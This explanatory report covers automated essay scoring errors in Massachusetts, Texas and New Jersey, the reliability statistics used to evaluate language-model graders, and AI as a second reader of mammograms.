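Researchers have often shown that automated scoring engines can give high scores to bad essays. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues invited writing experts to trick an Educational Testing Service engine. One expert repeated the same text 37 times and received the top score. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and a commercial engine scored the results highly. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Kabra and colleagues tested five scoring models on altered essays. Replacing as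 much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower its score, and adding irrelevant material raised scores on average.

A human second marker would notice an essay that repeats the same paragraph 37 times. But second markers receive an ordinary sample of scripts, which may not include such an essay, so the engine can pass the check without anyone learning how it would score one.

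Newer engines screen for the known tricks. Rhode Island's engine sends an essay to a person if it is off topic, largely copied from the question or longer than 30,000 characters. The Texas engine looks for repeated text, unfamiliar words and odd combinations of scores. Measurement Incorporated, the company that runs PEG, also argues that using a separate model for each question makes the engine reasonably robust to tricks. This argument rests on the engine's design, and a trial with altered essays would be better evidence.

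The screens can make mistakes too. The Texas engine gives 0 to an essay with fewer than nine words, or with at least 80% of its text copied from the passage or the instructions. These rules, along with others for blank answers, refusals and essays mainly in Spanish, determined the scores of about 10% of essays in spring 2024. The state does not send these essays to human markers, so a fault in the rules would probably be found only if a school appealed.

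### Massachusetts in 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' MCAS scores did not match the quality of their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The state then found that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article reports that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was over by early August.

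People had given a second score to 10% of the essays, but the errors were too rare to change the agreement statistics much, which may explain why a teacher found the fault first. The errors affected 0.19% of all essays, so a random tenth, or 75,000 essays, would include about 140 of them. Suppose all 140 were six points out, like the worst one in Lowell, and that scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The errors would add 140 × 36, or 5,040, to the total of squared gaps, which is 0.067 per essay. The squared gap expected by chance would be about 4.5, so kappa would fall by only 0.015, and the average score would fall by about a hundredth of a point. Neither change would come close to breaching the limits Rhode Island uses.

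Reviewing individual essays would have worked better, but only if the reviewer started with the largest gaps between human and engine scores. The two often differ by two points for ordinary reasons. If they did so on a tenth of essays, roughly the Texas rate, the sample would contain 7,500 such gaps, and 140 more would be easy to miss. Gaps of six points are much rarer, so a reviewer working in that order might have found the fault in an afternoon.

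This all assumes that the tenth was random, which is uncertain. The Massachusetts department calls it a "read-behind" for essays in grades 3 to 8, and told Boston.com that it was meant to compare scores and check for discrepancies. Rhode Island's report on the same tests describes a different tenth, in which expert markers scored the essays that the engine was least confident about. According to a footnote, this design produces no paired human and machine scores for writing. If the two states meant the same tenth, the sample was not random, and an essay that the engine had confidently scored 0 would not have been checked. But they may have been describing separate checks. Neither account explains how the scores were compared, or whether a large gap on a single essay would have led to an investigation.

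The cause is just as unclear. The state blamed a "temporary technical issue" and gave no details, so the episode is not evidence that the engine scores writing badly. It may not have processed the essays properly. Rhode Island's report lists several faults that send an essay to a person, including time-outs, unexpected characters and internal errors. But if the essay's text is missing when it reaches the engine, the system records a blank answer and no person sees it. A good essay could score 0 this way, but nothing published connects this fault to Lowell, and it would not explain the two essays whose scores were only slightly wrong.

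Re-marking a sample is a poor way to find a temporary fault of this kind. It can expose a harsh human marker because the harshness shows in almost any batch of scripts, but a technical fault might affect only one essay in five hundred. The approval test would be even less likely to catch such a fault, since Rhode Island's samples had only about 300 essays per model.

Massachusetts already uses a stronger check in grade 10, where a person and an engine both score every essay. The department's *MCAS Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Anticipated New Test Designs* drops essays from the grade 3 to 5 tests starting in 2027, which may eliminate the problem for those younger students.

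### Rescoring in Texas

Texas began using its automated scoring engine in December 2023, after a redesign of STAAR, the state's standardized test, greatly increased the amount of writing to be scored. The engine scores every answer first. People then score a random 10%, the answers that the engine flags as unusual, and those on which its confidence is lowest. They do not see the engine's score, and their score becomes the final one. In spring 2024 they scored 28% of 9.7 million answers.

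Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Districts made 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21% of requests.

That is not the engine's error rate, because districts chose which tests to send. They pay $50 for each test whose score stays the same, so they have reason to pick essays that look scored too low, or students just below a passing mark. The rules also don't let a score go down, as Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains. If the engine had scored a student too high, the review would not show it.

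Even without any selection, some scores would rise because people disagree. In the state's random sample from 2024, two human markers gave different scores for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, depending on the grade. Their averages were almost identical, so when they disagreed, the second marker must have given the higher score about half the time. A new marker would therefore raise the ideas score on roughly 16% to 20% of essays, even if a person had scored them the first time. The comparison is rough, since reported essay scores combine two readings and a test contains other answers. But it suggests that a rise in 21% of tests could come largely from ordinary disagreement between markers.

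San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) includes a different figure, which state officials prefer, that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of open-ended answers. This is no better as an error rate, because more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests and nobody rescored most of their answers.

People had originally scored about a quarter of all answers, but 42% of those whose scores went up in 2026. The engine had scored the other 58%. People's share may be higher because the engine passes them the borderline and unusual answers, whose scores are the most likely to change, rather than because they score less accurately. Calculating error rates for people and the engine would require knowing how many of the submitted answers people had originally scored.

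The random sample is better evidence on whether the engine is harsh, because neither districts nor the engine chose the essays. In 2024 the engine's average score for ideas was slightly higher than the human average in seven of eight grades. The averages exclude essays that the engine or a person had flagged, including the automatic zeros, but they are still evidence against the suspicion that the engine generally marks down good writing.

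In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up, compared with 28% for all grades. Selection and ordinary disagreement could explain many one-point rises, but are unlikely to explain so many rises of four or more. The state has attributed such differences in general to variability in marking. Explaining the third-grade results specifically would require rescoring a random sample of that year's third-grade essays, with scores allowed to rise or fall.

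A Texas court considered the rescoring figures when it ruled against a group of districts that had challenged the testing system. Chief Justice Scott Brister's July 2025 opinion held that rescoring can show whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not which score was right. That reasoning is sound for gaps of a point or two, but less convincing for an essay that moves from 0 to 6, where a few more readers could settle which score was right.

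Texas sometimes reviews every answer of a given type. In 2026 experts rechecked short typed responses, such as a word or a number, on more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on 1.7% of them, which affected about 27,200 students. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, notes that the scoring engine had graded none of these responses. Because districts had not chosen which exams to review, the 1.7% is a much better measure of how many needed correction than any of the essay figures.

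Whether a student benefits from an appeal depends on who is willing to pay for it. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district submitted 59 tests for rescoring, and 22 scores rose, turning seven failures into passes. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that the school's mostly low-income parents would have risked $50 on their own. The state now also rescores some essays for free when a student is one point short of the next performance level, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

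### New Jersey in 2026

New Jersey introduced adaptive tests in 2026, in which a student's earlier answers determine the later questions. Cambium, which supplies the Texas engine, oversees them. State officials told Government Technology that the scoring does not use generative AI and that people check its accuracy at several stages. An engine alone scored about 90% of the previous year's essays. The newsletter ClassCloud reports that Cambium expects about 25% of answers to go to people this time, which would give human markers more of the writing than before.

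The accuracy of the new scores was still unknown in June. When asked for standard errors, reliability data or similar information about the new tests, the state replied that it had not yet calculated them (New Jersey Department of Education, *NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026). Such delays are not unusual (Rhode Island's technical report on its spring 2025 tests is dated January 2026), but a family that wants to dispute a score cannot wait that long.

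### Language models as markers

The engines in these states are trained on human scores for the same question they will mark. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot usually skips this training. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of general-purpose language models as essay markers. In the 38 studies that reported a quadratic weighted kappa, the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

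The range is so wide partly because the studies cover different languages, age groups, scoring guides and instructions to the model, and because some published only their best result. Li and colleagues sensibly did not calculate an overall average. Most of the studies found values above 0.30, but 0.30 is well below what Rhode Island requires. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so the results are out of date for current models.

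The synthesis still shows why a school shouldn't rely on an agreement figure from another setting. A kappa of 0.90 for university essays is weak evidence of how reliably a system would score nine-year-olds' essays, and only three of the studies dealt specifically with elementary pupils. To find out, the school would have to double-mark a sample of its own essays. Reliability coefficients for language models that grade other models' answers raise further problems.

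The distinction between the two kinds of marker is also becoming less clear. Measurement Incorporated now advertises that PEG uses language models, though it still trains the engine on human scores, and only on those from its most accurate markers.

### The case for human checks

Human markers are an imperfect standard for scoring engines. When two people scored the same grade 4 reading answer for Massachusetts and Rhode Island, they gave the same score 57% of the time, and their kappa was 0.61. An engine with that kappa would fail Rhode Island's test, but people still mark those answers. On short answers in Texas, the engine matched the final human score 87% of the time, while two people matched each other 85% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the engine because experts had already corrected some of the final scores, but it does not suggest that the engine marks badly.

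An engine's bias needs closer watching than one person's because a single engine scores most of a state's essays, whereas a harsh human marker affects only one pile of scripts and other markers may be lenient. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises research with Richard Patz and Mark Wilson on combined human and machine scoring, which found that consistent bias in markers caused more error than random inconsistency in the machine. Testing bodies can readily detect this kind of bias by comparing average scores on a random sample.

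Such comparisons can find large faults, whatever the source, because large faults change the averages. In 2004 Connecticut noticed that its test results did not match an earlier pilot, and the contractor rescored the written answers of some 120,000 students (Archer, 2004, *Connecticut Tests Delayed By Scoring Glitches*).

Appeals can catch the rarer errors that don't show up in averages, if someone reads the essays. Massachusetts gives districts a period each year to report problems before scores become final. The Lowell teacher complained during that period, and that one complaint led to the correction of about 1,400 essays in 145 districts. Texas can also correct an engine's mistakes in bulk. If its engine stops matching human scores closely enough, the state pauses it, reprograms it and rescores every affected answer, according to The Austin Chronicle.

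Having people score everything would cost Texas an extra $15 million to $20 million a year by the state's estimate, and would take four to five times as many markers. It would avoid technical faults in the scoring engine, but two people would still disagree about a third of the essays. Some of that money might do more good if spent on a second reading wherever a score looks very inconsistent with the student's other work.

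## Reliability statistics applied to language models that grade

Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a developer may need to compare thousands of its answers with those of the old version. People are too slow and expensive for most of this work, so developers often use a model grader, which is a language model that scores the output of people or of other models. The grader receives a question, one or two answers, and grading instructions. It might check an answer against a list of criteria, rate it from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two answers.

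Essay-scoring engines are trained on human scores for the question they will mark, but a model grader often has only its instruction. Checking it against human graders means paying people to mark a sample. Since the 1930s, psychologists have had formulas that estimate a test's reliability from one sitting without knowing the right marks, and evaluators have begun to apply such formulas to model graders' verdicts as a potentially cheaper check. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three of these statistics and finds that none can isolate the grader's own performance.

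### A coefficient with no place for the grader

Zhu built a set of answers whose correct marks were known in advance. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten claims that a complete answer would contain. Each of the 210 answers included a random subset of its question's claims, often with a similar-sounding but different sentence in place of a missing one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded the answers by marking each claim as present or absent.

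One answer, about how a refrigerator works, contained five of the ten claims. It also stated the direction of heat flow backwards, which did not mislead Claude. But Claude ticked the claim that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned, and so scored the answer 6 instead of 5.

Claude returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. For these, Zhu calculated the Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. Here the items are checklist lines, and the answers take the place of people:

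KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of checklist lines, and p is the share of answers that get a tick on a given line. If ticks on different lines were uncorrelated, the variance of the answers' total scores would equal the sum of p(1 − p) across the lines, and KR-20 would be 0. KR-20 rises when answers that earn one tick tend to earn others, because the totals then vary more.

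In the correct verdicts, each claim was present in about 55% of answers, so the item variances sum to roughly 10 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.48. The variance of the totals was about 4.67, so KR-20 is about 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or 0.52. The exact values were 0.5231 for the correct verdicts and 0.5223 for Claude's.

A grader that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20 as Claude, which got 85 of 1,800 verdicts wrong (4.72%). The match is partly luck, because independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Claude's errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again.

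The formula uses a table with a row for each answer and a column for each checklist line, so it cannot represent the grader. If a grader wrongly ticks the line about valves for every answer, that line appears easy. If the grader is too generous to some answers across the whole checklist, those answers appear better than they are. Separating the grader's contribution requires either the correct verdicts or a second table, made by another grader or by the same grader with a reworded instruction.

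The choice of answers can change the coefficient far more than the grader's mistakes do. Zhu simulated graders with different error rates and varied the spread in answer quality, where quality is an answer's chance of containing any given claim. The table shows the average KR-20.

| Chance of containing a claim | 4.72% of verdicts wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
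| From 30% to 70% | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| From 20% to 80% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| From 10% to 90% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

A grader with the same error rate as Claude can have a coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader that is wrong 20% of the time on very varied answers gets about the same coefficient as one that is wrong 10% of the time on less varied answers. Exams for people have the same weakness, since a test looks less reliable when the candidates are about equally good.

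### Counting the errors directly

Claude ticked 10.4% of the claims that were absent (the false-accept rate) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present (the false-reject rate). All but one of its 85 errors were in the answer's favour. A developer who used Claude to decide which answers were good enough would pass too many. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the errors, so rewriting those lines would be a sensible first fix.

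Calculating these rates requires knowing the correct verdicts, which Zhu did because the answers were constructed. The task was also close to spotting sentences, and Zhu expects graders to make more errors on realistic checklists. With a pass mark of five claims, Claude's pass-or-fail decision was right for 92.8% of the answers it scored, but for 79.5% of all 210 answers if the 30 without usable verdicts count as errors.

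The other two statistics do not measure the grader's accuracy, although they appear to. Both give the correct verdicts a lower score than Claude's, which a measure of accuracy should not do. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.600 for Claude's verdicts and 0.543 for the correct ones at a pass mark of five. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result that a much larger pool of similar checklist lines would give, was 0.812 for Claude's verdicts and 0.781 for the correct ones. An exam board that draws questions from a large pool may want this estimate, but a developer with a fixed checklist needs to know whether the grader applied those ten lines correctly.

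Zhu suggests also calculating any borrowed statistic on correct verdicts, at least for a sample. If the value is about the same as for the grader's verdicts, the statistic provides little information about the grader.

### Noise audits for people and models

Another way to learn about a judge is to give the same cases to several judges and compare the results. Organisations do this with people in what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a noise audit. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains their terms for cancer doctors, who outline the area that radiation should hit. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, as when one doctor always draws larger areas than another. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle particular cases, such as a certain type of tumour. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise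 that comes from passing conditions such as tiredness. The quantities combine as squares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If level noise among a group of markers is 3 marks and pattern noise is 4, total noise is 5. Halving the pattern noise would reduce the total only to about 3.6.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, questions Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's claim that AI could remove noise from decisions. A program doesn't get tired, so it can have much less occasion noise than a person, but removing noise doesn't remove bias. For *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, a small hackathon project, Ng, Reese and Zeneli had two language models predict the outcomes of legal cases repeatedly. The models gave nearly the same answers each time, but their accuracy was close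 to chance.

Level noise between model graders can be very large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. Their correlations with human scores were still all between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores how high or low the marks are overall. On a set of English essays, the spread among models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

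This is the easiest kind of noise to correct. An evaluator can have people mark 30 to 100 essays, measure how far the model's scores differ from theirs, and adjust the model's scores. But the correction may not last, because new versions of models shifted the scores by as much as 133 points. Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, and a set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no closer to the human scores.

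### Repeating, rewording and reordering

The simplest test of a model grader is to send it the same request again, which measures something like occasion noise. Developers try to eliminate this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times each at that setting and found that verdicts still changed, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the grader and benchmark. The study did not isolate the causes and tested only one cloud platform, so other providers' systems may behave differently.

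Most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts, but the models at the top of its ranking were the same in all ten runs. Two versions of Claude Sonnet were less consistent, and the top three or top five in their rankings changed order in about half of the comparisons between runs. Changing the grader made more difference than repeating the request. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. With Gemini as the grader, 12 of these expectations held in every run, but only 8 held with every grader that assessed them.

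Rewording the instruction tests whether its wording affects the grades. People who mark exams usually work from one scoring guide, so ordinary noise audits have no separate term for this effect. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 graders judge 880 items under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The graders received each wording twice, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurred without rewording.

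Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss met the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The loss was about three times as large for 1-to-5 ratings of coherence as for any of the other tasks, which asked for a choice between two options. Evaluators who want stable verdicts may therefore do better to ask which of two summaries is clearer than to ask for a score.

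Tests of how rewording affects graders are easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of theirs partly because the better answer always came first, so a grader that always chose the first option looked perfect. One of the rewordings had also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made steady graders look inconsistent. Even in the new version, rewording can appear harmless when a grader often contradicts itself under one wording, because its agreement can't fall much further. The researchers don't interpret results for such graders.

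Setting the temperature to zero can hide the effect of wording. Suppose a grader chooses answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. Two requests with the same wording will produce different verdicts 48% of the time. At temperature zero, the grader gives its most likely verdict, so it always chooses A under the first wording and B under the second. An evaluator who only repeats the request would find no variation, although the verdict now depends entirely on the wording.

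In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical requests produced different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, while their measure of variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The lower temperature still helped overall, since agreement between requests with different wordings rose from 57% to 71%. But repeating a request became a much worse guide to how much the verdicts would change under another reasonable instruction.

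Feng and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers. For some graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5, order accounted for more of the variation than repetition or rewording did. Claude Haiku was also the most consistent grader in Ayyagari's repeated runs, changing only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark. In Zhu's study, however, it marked a tenth of the absent claims as present. The three studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they show that a grader's consistency under repetition reveals little about its other faults.

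Two further studies support the same conclusion. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that, in every condition it compared, changing the instruction caused larger shifts than repeating it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered the text being graded. Colloquial wording changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, but only about 2% of a GPT model's. Newer or larger graders tended to be more robust, so at least this kind of instability seems to be shrinking.

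Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to combine these tests using generalizability theory, which splits the variance of scores into parts due to the answers, the wording, the model and the individual run. In an example with simulated ratings, real differences between answers have a variance of 1.089. Changes in the answers' relative scores add 0.278 when they depend on the wording or the model, and 0.108 when they vary from run to run.

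If an evaluator repeats the same request to one model, the 0.278 is the same every time, so it looks like a real difference between answers. Reliability then appears to be (1.089 + 0.278) / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108), or 0.93. If the scores are meant to hold for any reasonable wording and any competent model, the 0.278 counts as error, and reliability is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74.

In the same example, five runs of one model with one wording would raise the reliability from 0.74 to only 0.78. Four requests spread over two wordings and two models would raise it to 0.88. Real graders would give different figures, but the calculation shows why an evaluator might spend a limited budget on different wordings and models rather than repeated runs. This variety would still not reveal a bias that all the graders share. The simulated models gave higher marks to longer answers, and neither the reliability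 figures nor the agreement with human scores revealed this bias.

### Agreement with people

If repeated runs and reworded instructions cannot show that a grader is right, evaluators need to compare it with people. Many don't report this comparison in a usable form. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking flights. Twenty-six of the papers reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa.

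Without kappa's correction for chance, two graders who pass almost everything can seem to agree well by luck alone. Caban cites a study in which a text-matching program had a kappa of 0.049 with human annotators. GPT-4o mini reached 0.567, and two people reached 0.835 with each other.

Some of the 26 papers had no rater agreement to report. Five of the 55 papers didn't rate anything, and others used fixed programs to score results. A program that checks whether an agent booked the right flight has no second rater to agree with, although people can still check whether its rule is right. Caban chose the sample to cover different kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often papers in the field leave out agreement.

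Caban's survey also shows that graders can agree while supplying false evidence. Caban and three language models coded the same papers and largely agreed on which statistic each paper reported (0.834 on a chance-corrected scale). Caban had asked the models to quote the sentence behind each answer, but for each kind of question, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

Close agreement with people is not enough either. In *EVOCOWORK*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 240 office tasks, such as correcting a spreadsheet or turning a report into slides. Programs with rules for each task, rather than language models, do most of the grading, but either kind of grader can be checked against human ratings. Three people rated 60 outputs of each type. The programs' scores were closest to the human ones on spreadsheets, where they differed by an average of 3.8 points out of 100.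 The average difference was 9.6 points on presentations, where a model also judged the appearance of some slides.

The researchers then submitted empty and corrupt files, which should have scored zero. The presentation graders gave zero every time, but the spreadsheet graders did so on only 45% of tasks when the file was empty and 43% when it was corrupt. Some of their other scores were negative, because they can deduct points, but some were positive even though there was no valid spreadsheet. Essay-scoring engines similarly gave undeserved credit for repeated paragraphs. A developer should therefore compare graders with people on ordinary work and separately test them on files that obviously deserve zero, especially if AI agents will learn from the scores.

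### When experts disagree or are wrong

All these comparisons assume that the human ratings are a good standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, each rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, addiction and psychosis. They used 5-point scales for eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

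The three psychiatrists' pooled reliability was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. Averaging their ratings raised the figure to 0.525, still well below what the researchers would call good. Disagreement was among the highest for replies about suicide, where a wrong rating could do the most harm.

Zhu's warning about coefficients applies here too. If most of the replies were similar in quality, the reliability coefficient would be low even if the psychiatrists' ratings were fairly close. The ratings deviated by an average of roughly half a point on the 5-point scales, which seems less serious than the coefficient of 0.269 suggests.

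The disagreement was plainly about standards, though, when the psychiatrists rated how clearly each reply set out the limits of what a chatbot can do. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high rating required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

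Averaging the two ratings gives a 3, which matches neither expert's view. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still mix incompatible standards. A model grader trained to match that average would learn a standard that perhaps no psychiatrist holds. A grader that agreed perfectly with Expert A would appear badly wrong when compared with Expert C.

Experts can also agree when their facts are wrong. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, studied four clinical examiners who each graded 30 final-year medical students on a simulated children's emergency in virtual reality. The examiners described aloud what they saw and then explained their grades. The researchers compared these statements with a record of every action each student took.

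The examiners' grades agreed well, with chance-corrected values of about 0.65 to 0.86. Yet 73 of the 120 transcripts contained at least one factual error. Half of the 104 errors were claims that a student had done something they had not. The other half attributed a real action to the wrong person, such as crediting the child with information that the carer had given. One examiner marked a student down for requesting a lumbar puncture, which the student had not done.

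Of the 104 errors, 53 affected grades. Correcting them lowered the pass mark from 46.3% to 45.2% and moved one student from a fail to a pass. The agreement statistics could not have revealed these errors because they compare only the grades. The researchers also built a system that uses a language model to check examiners' statements against the record. It found 76.7% of the errors, and 69.9% of the errors it flagged were real, so a person would still need to review them. The model can check the human standard here because the record does not depend on anyone's opinion.

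### Keeping more than one rating

The problems in the two studies need different fixes. The lumbar puncture either happened or it didn't, so keeping the examiner's version as another point of view would only preserve the mistake. The psychiatrists could agree on what a reply said and still rate it differently. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that keep this second kind of disagreement instead of averaging it away, and they describe several precedents. The CrowdTruth project treats disagreement between annotators as a possible sign that an item is ambiguous. Some researchers who evaluate search engines use variation between assessors as information about how uncertain a relevance rating is.

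In a simple version, evaluators store each expert's rating separately. They can then measure how well a model grader predicts Expert A's ratings and Expert C's without first deciding who is right. They can also report the spread of the experts' ratings, which distinguishes a reply rated 3, 3 and 3 from one rated 1, 3 and 5. This is expensive because the same experts must rate enough replies for their standards to become clear. Three psychiatrists also cannot represent all the views in their profession.

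A study can also compare models with experts without assuming the experts are correct. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four model graders, now old, with three raters trained in psychiatry. The researchers tested separately whether the models ranked chatbots in the same order as the experts and whether they used the scale the same way. The models generally gave higher ratings than the experts. They were more reliable on whether a reply offered useful guidance than on empathy, and less so on safety and relevance.

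The researchers averaged each chatbot's ratings over 1,000 conversations before calculating reliability. Their coefficients are therefore relevant to choosing between chatbots, but they don't show whether a grader could pick out the one dangerous reply in a conversation.

Evaluators can reduce some disagreements by asking narrower questions. Experts A and C would probably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A model grader could also answer both questions, and researchers could measure its false-accept and false-reject rates on each, as Zhu did. The developer would still have to decide whether a reply without the reminder is acceptable, because a person who writes to the chatbot about suicide receives only one reply.

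## Double reading of mammograms when one reader is a machine

Radiologists who disagree about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually find out who was right, because a biopsy or the next few years will show whether the woman had cancer. Researchers can therefore use patients' outcomes to evaluate double reading as a check on human judgement, including when a machine is one of the readers. Psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's replies differently, by contrast, may never learn whose rating was better.

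European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram, but programmes organise this differently. In Norway, two radiologists independently score the images from 1 to 5. If either gives a 2 or higher, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*). In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict.

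Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. For comparison, Norway's programme finds about 6 per 1,000. Having a second reader doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists, so health services would like software to do some of the reading.

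### How much a second reader adds

If one reader's suspicion is enough to get a woman recalled, a pair of readers fails only when both miss the cancer. When each reader misses a share q of cancers, this happens at the following rate:

joint miss rate = q² + r·q(1 − q)

Here r is the error correlation, the degree to which the two readers make errors on the same cases. If r = 0, their misses are independent, and both readers miss a fraction q² of the cancers. The second reader catches nothing the first missed when r = 1, because they miss exactly the same cancers. Since both readers have the same miss rate, r equals the error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues used, calculated on cancers alone.

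The table shows the result for two readers who each miss 15% of cancers.

| Error correlation | Cancers both readers miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 9.9% | 34% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% |

Two readers can have correlated errors without influencing each other. Suppose one cancer in ten is faint, and each reader misses three-quarters of the faint ones but only one in twelve of the rest. Each then misses 15% overall. Even if they work in separate rooms, both miss 0.1 × 0.75² + 0.9 × (1/12)², or 6.3%, of the cancers, because both tend to miss the faint ones.

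A machine with the same miss rate as a second radiologist could be a better or worse partner, depending on how often it misses the same cancers as the first radiologist.

### Which cancers each of them misses

Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers of Malignant Lesions*, looked for cancers on which a commercial program and human readers had disagreed. They searched 1,829 mammograms from six European institutions and found 26 such cancers, 15 missed by the program and 11 by human readers. The cancers missed by the program had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by human readers.

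Fourteen radiologists then described the 26 cancers without knowing whether a person or the program had missed each one. They rated the cancers that people had missed "very likely" to be malignant more often than those the program had missed (32.5% of ratings against 19.5%). The researchers suggest that people had often overlooked something visible, whereas the program had found the area but scored it below the threshold for recall.

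Twenty-six cases are too few to establish this result, but it is worth following up. Ten of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua, one radiologist measured all the tumours, and the fourteen agreed poorly on what they saw. The small number of human misses is also puzzling. As published, the selection rule required only one reader to be mistaken. Between 3 and 14 people had read each mammogram, and the collection contained 421 cancers, so many more than 11 should have qualified.

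The evidence on false alarms is better. Martiniussen and colleagues ran two programs on 130,031 Norwegian mammograms and reviewed 240 that both programs had placed in the riskiest 5%. Half were from women who stayed free of cancer for up to six years, and half were from women with cancer. In the healthy women, about 70% of the programs' marks were on calcifications alone (small calcium deposits, often harmless). Calcifications alone accounted for 25% of the cancers. Masses with spiky edges accounted for 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms.

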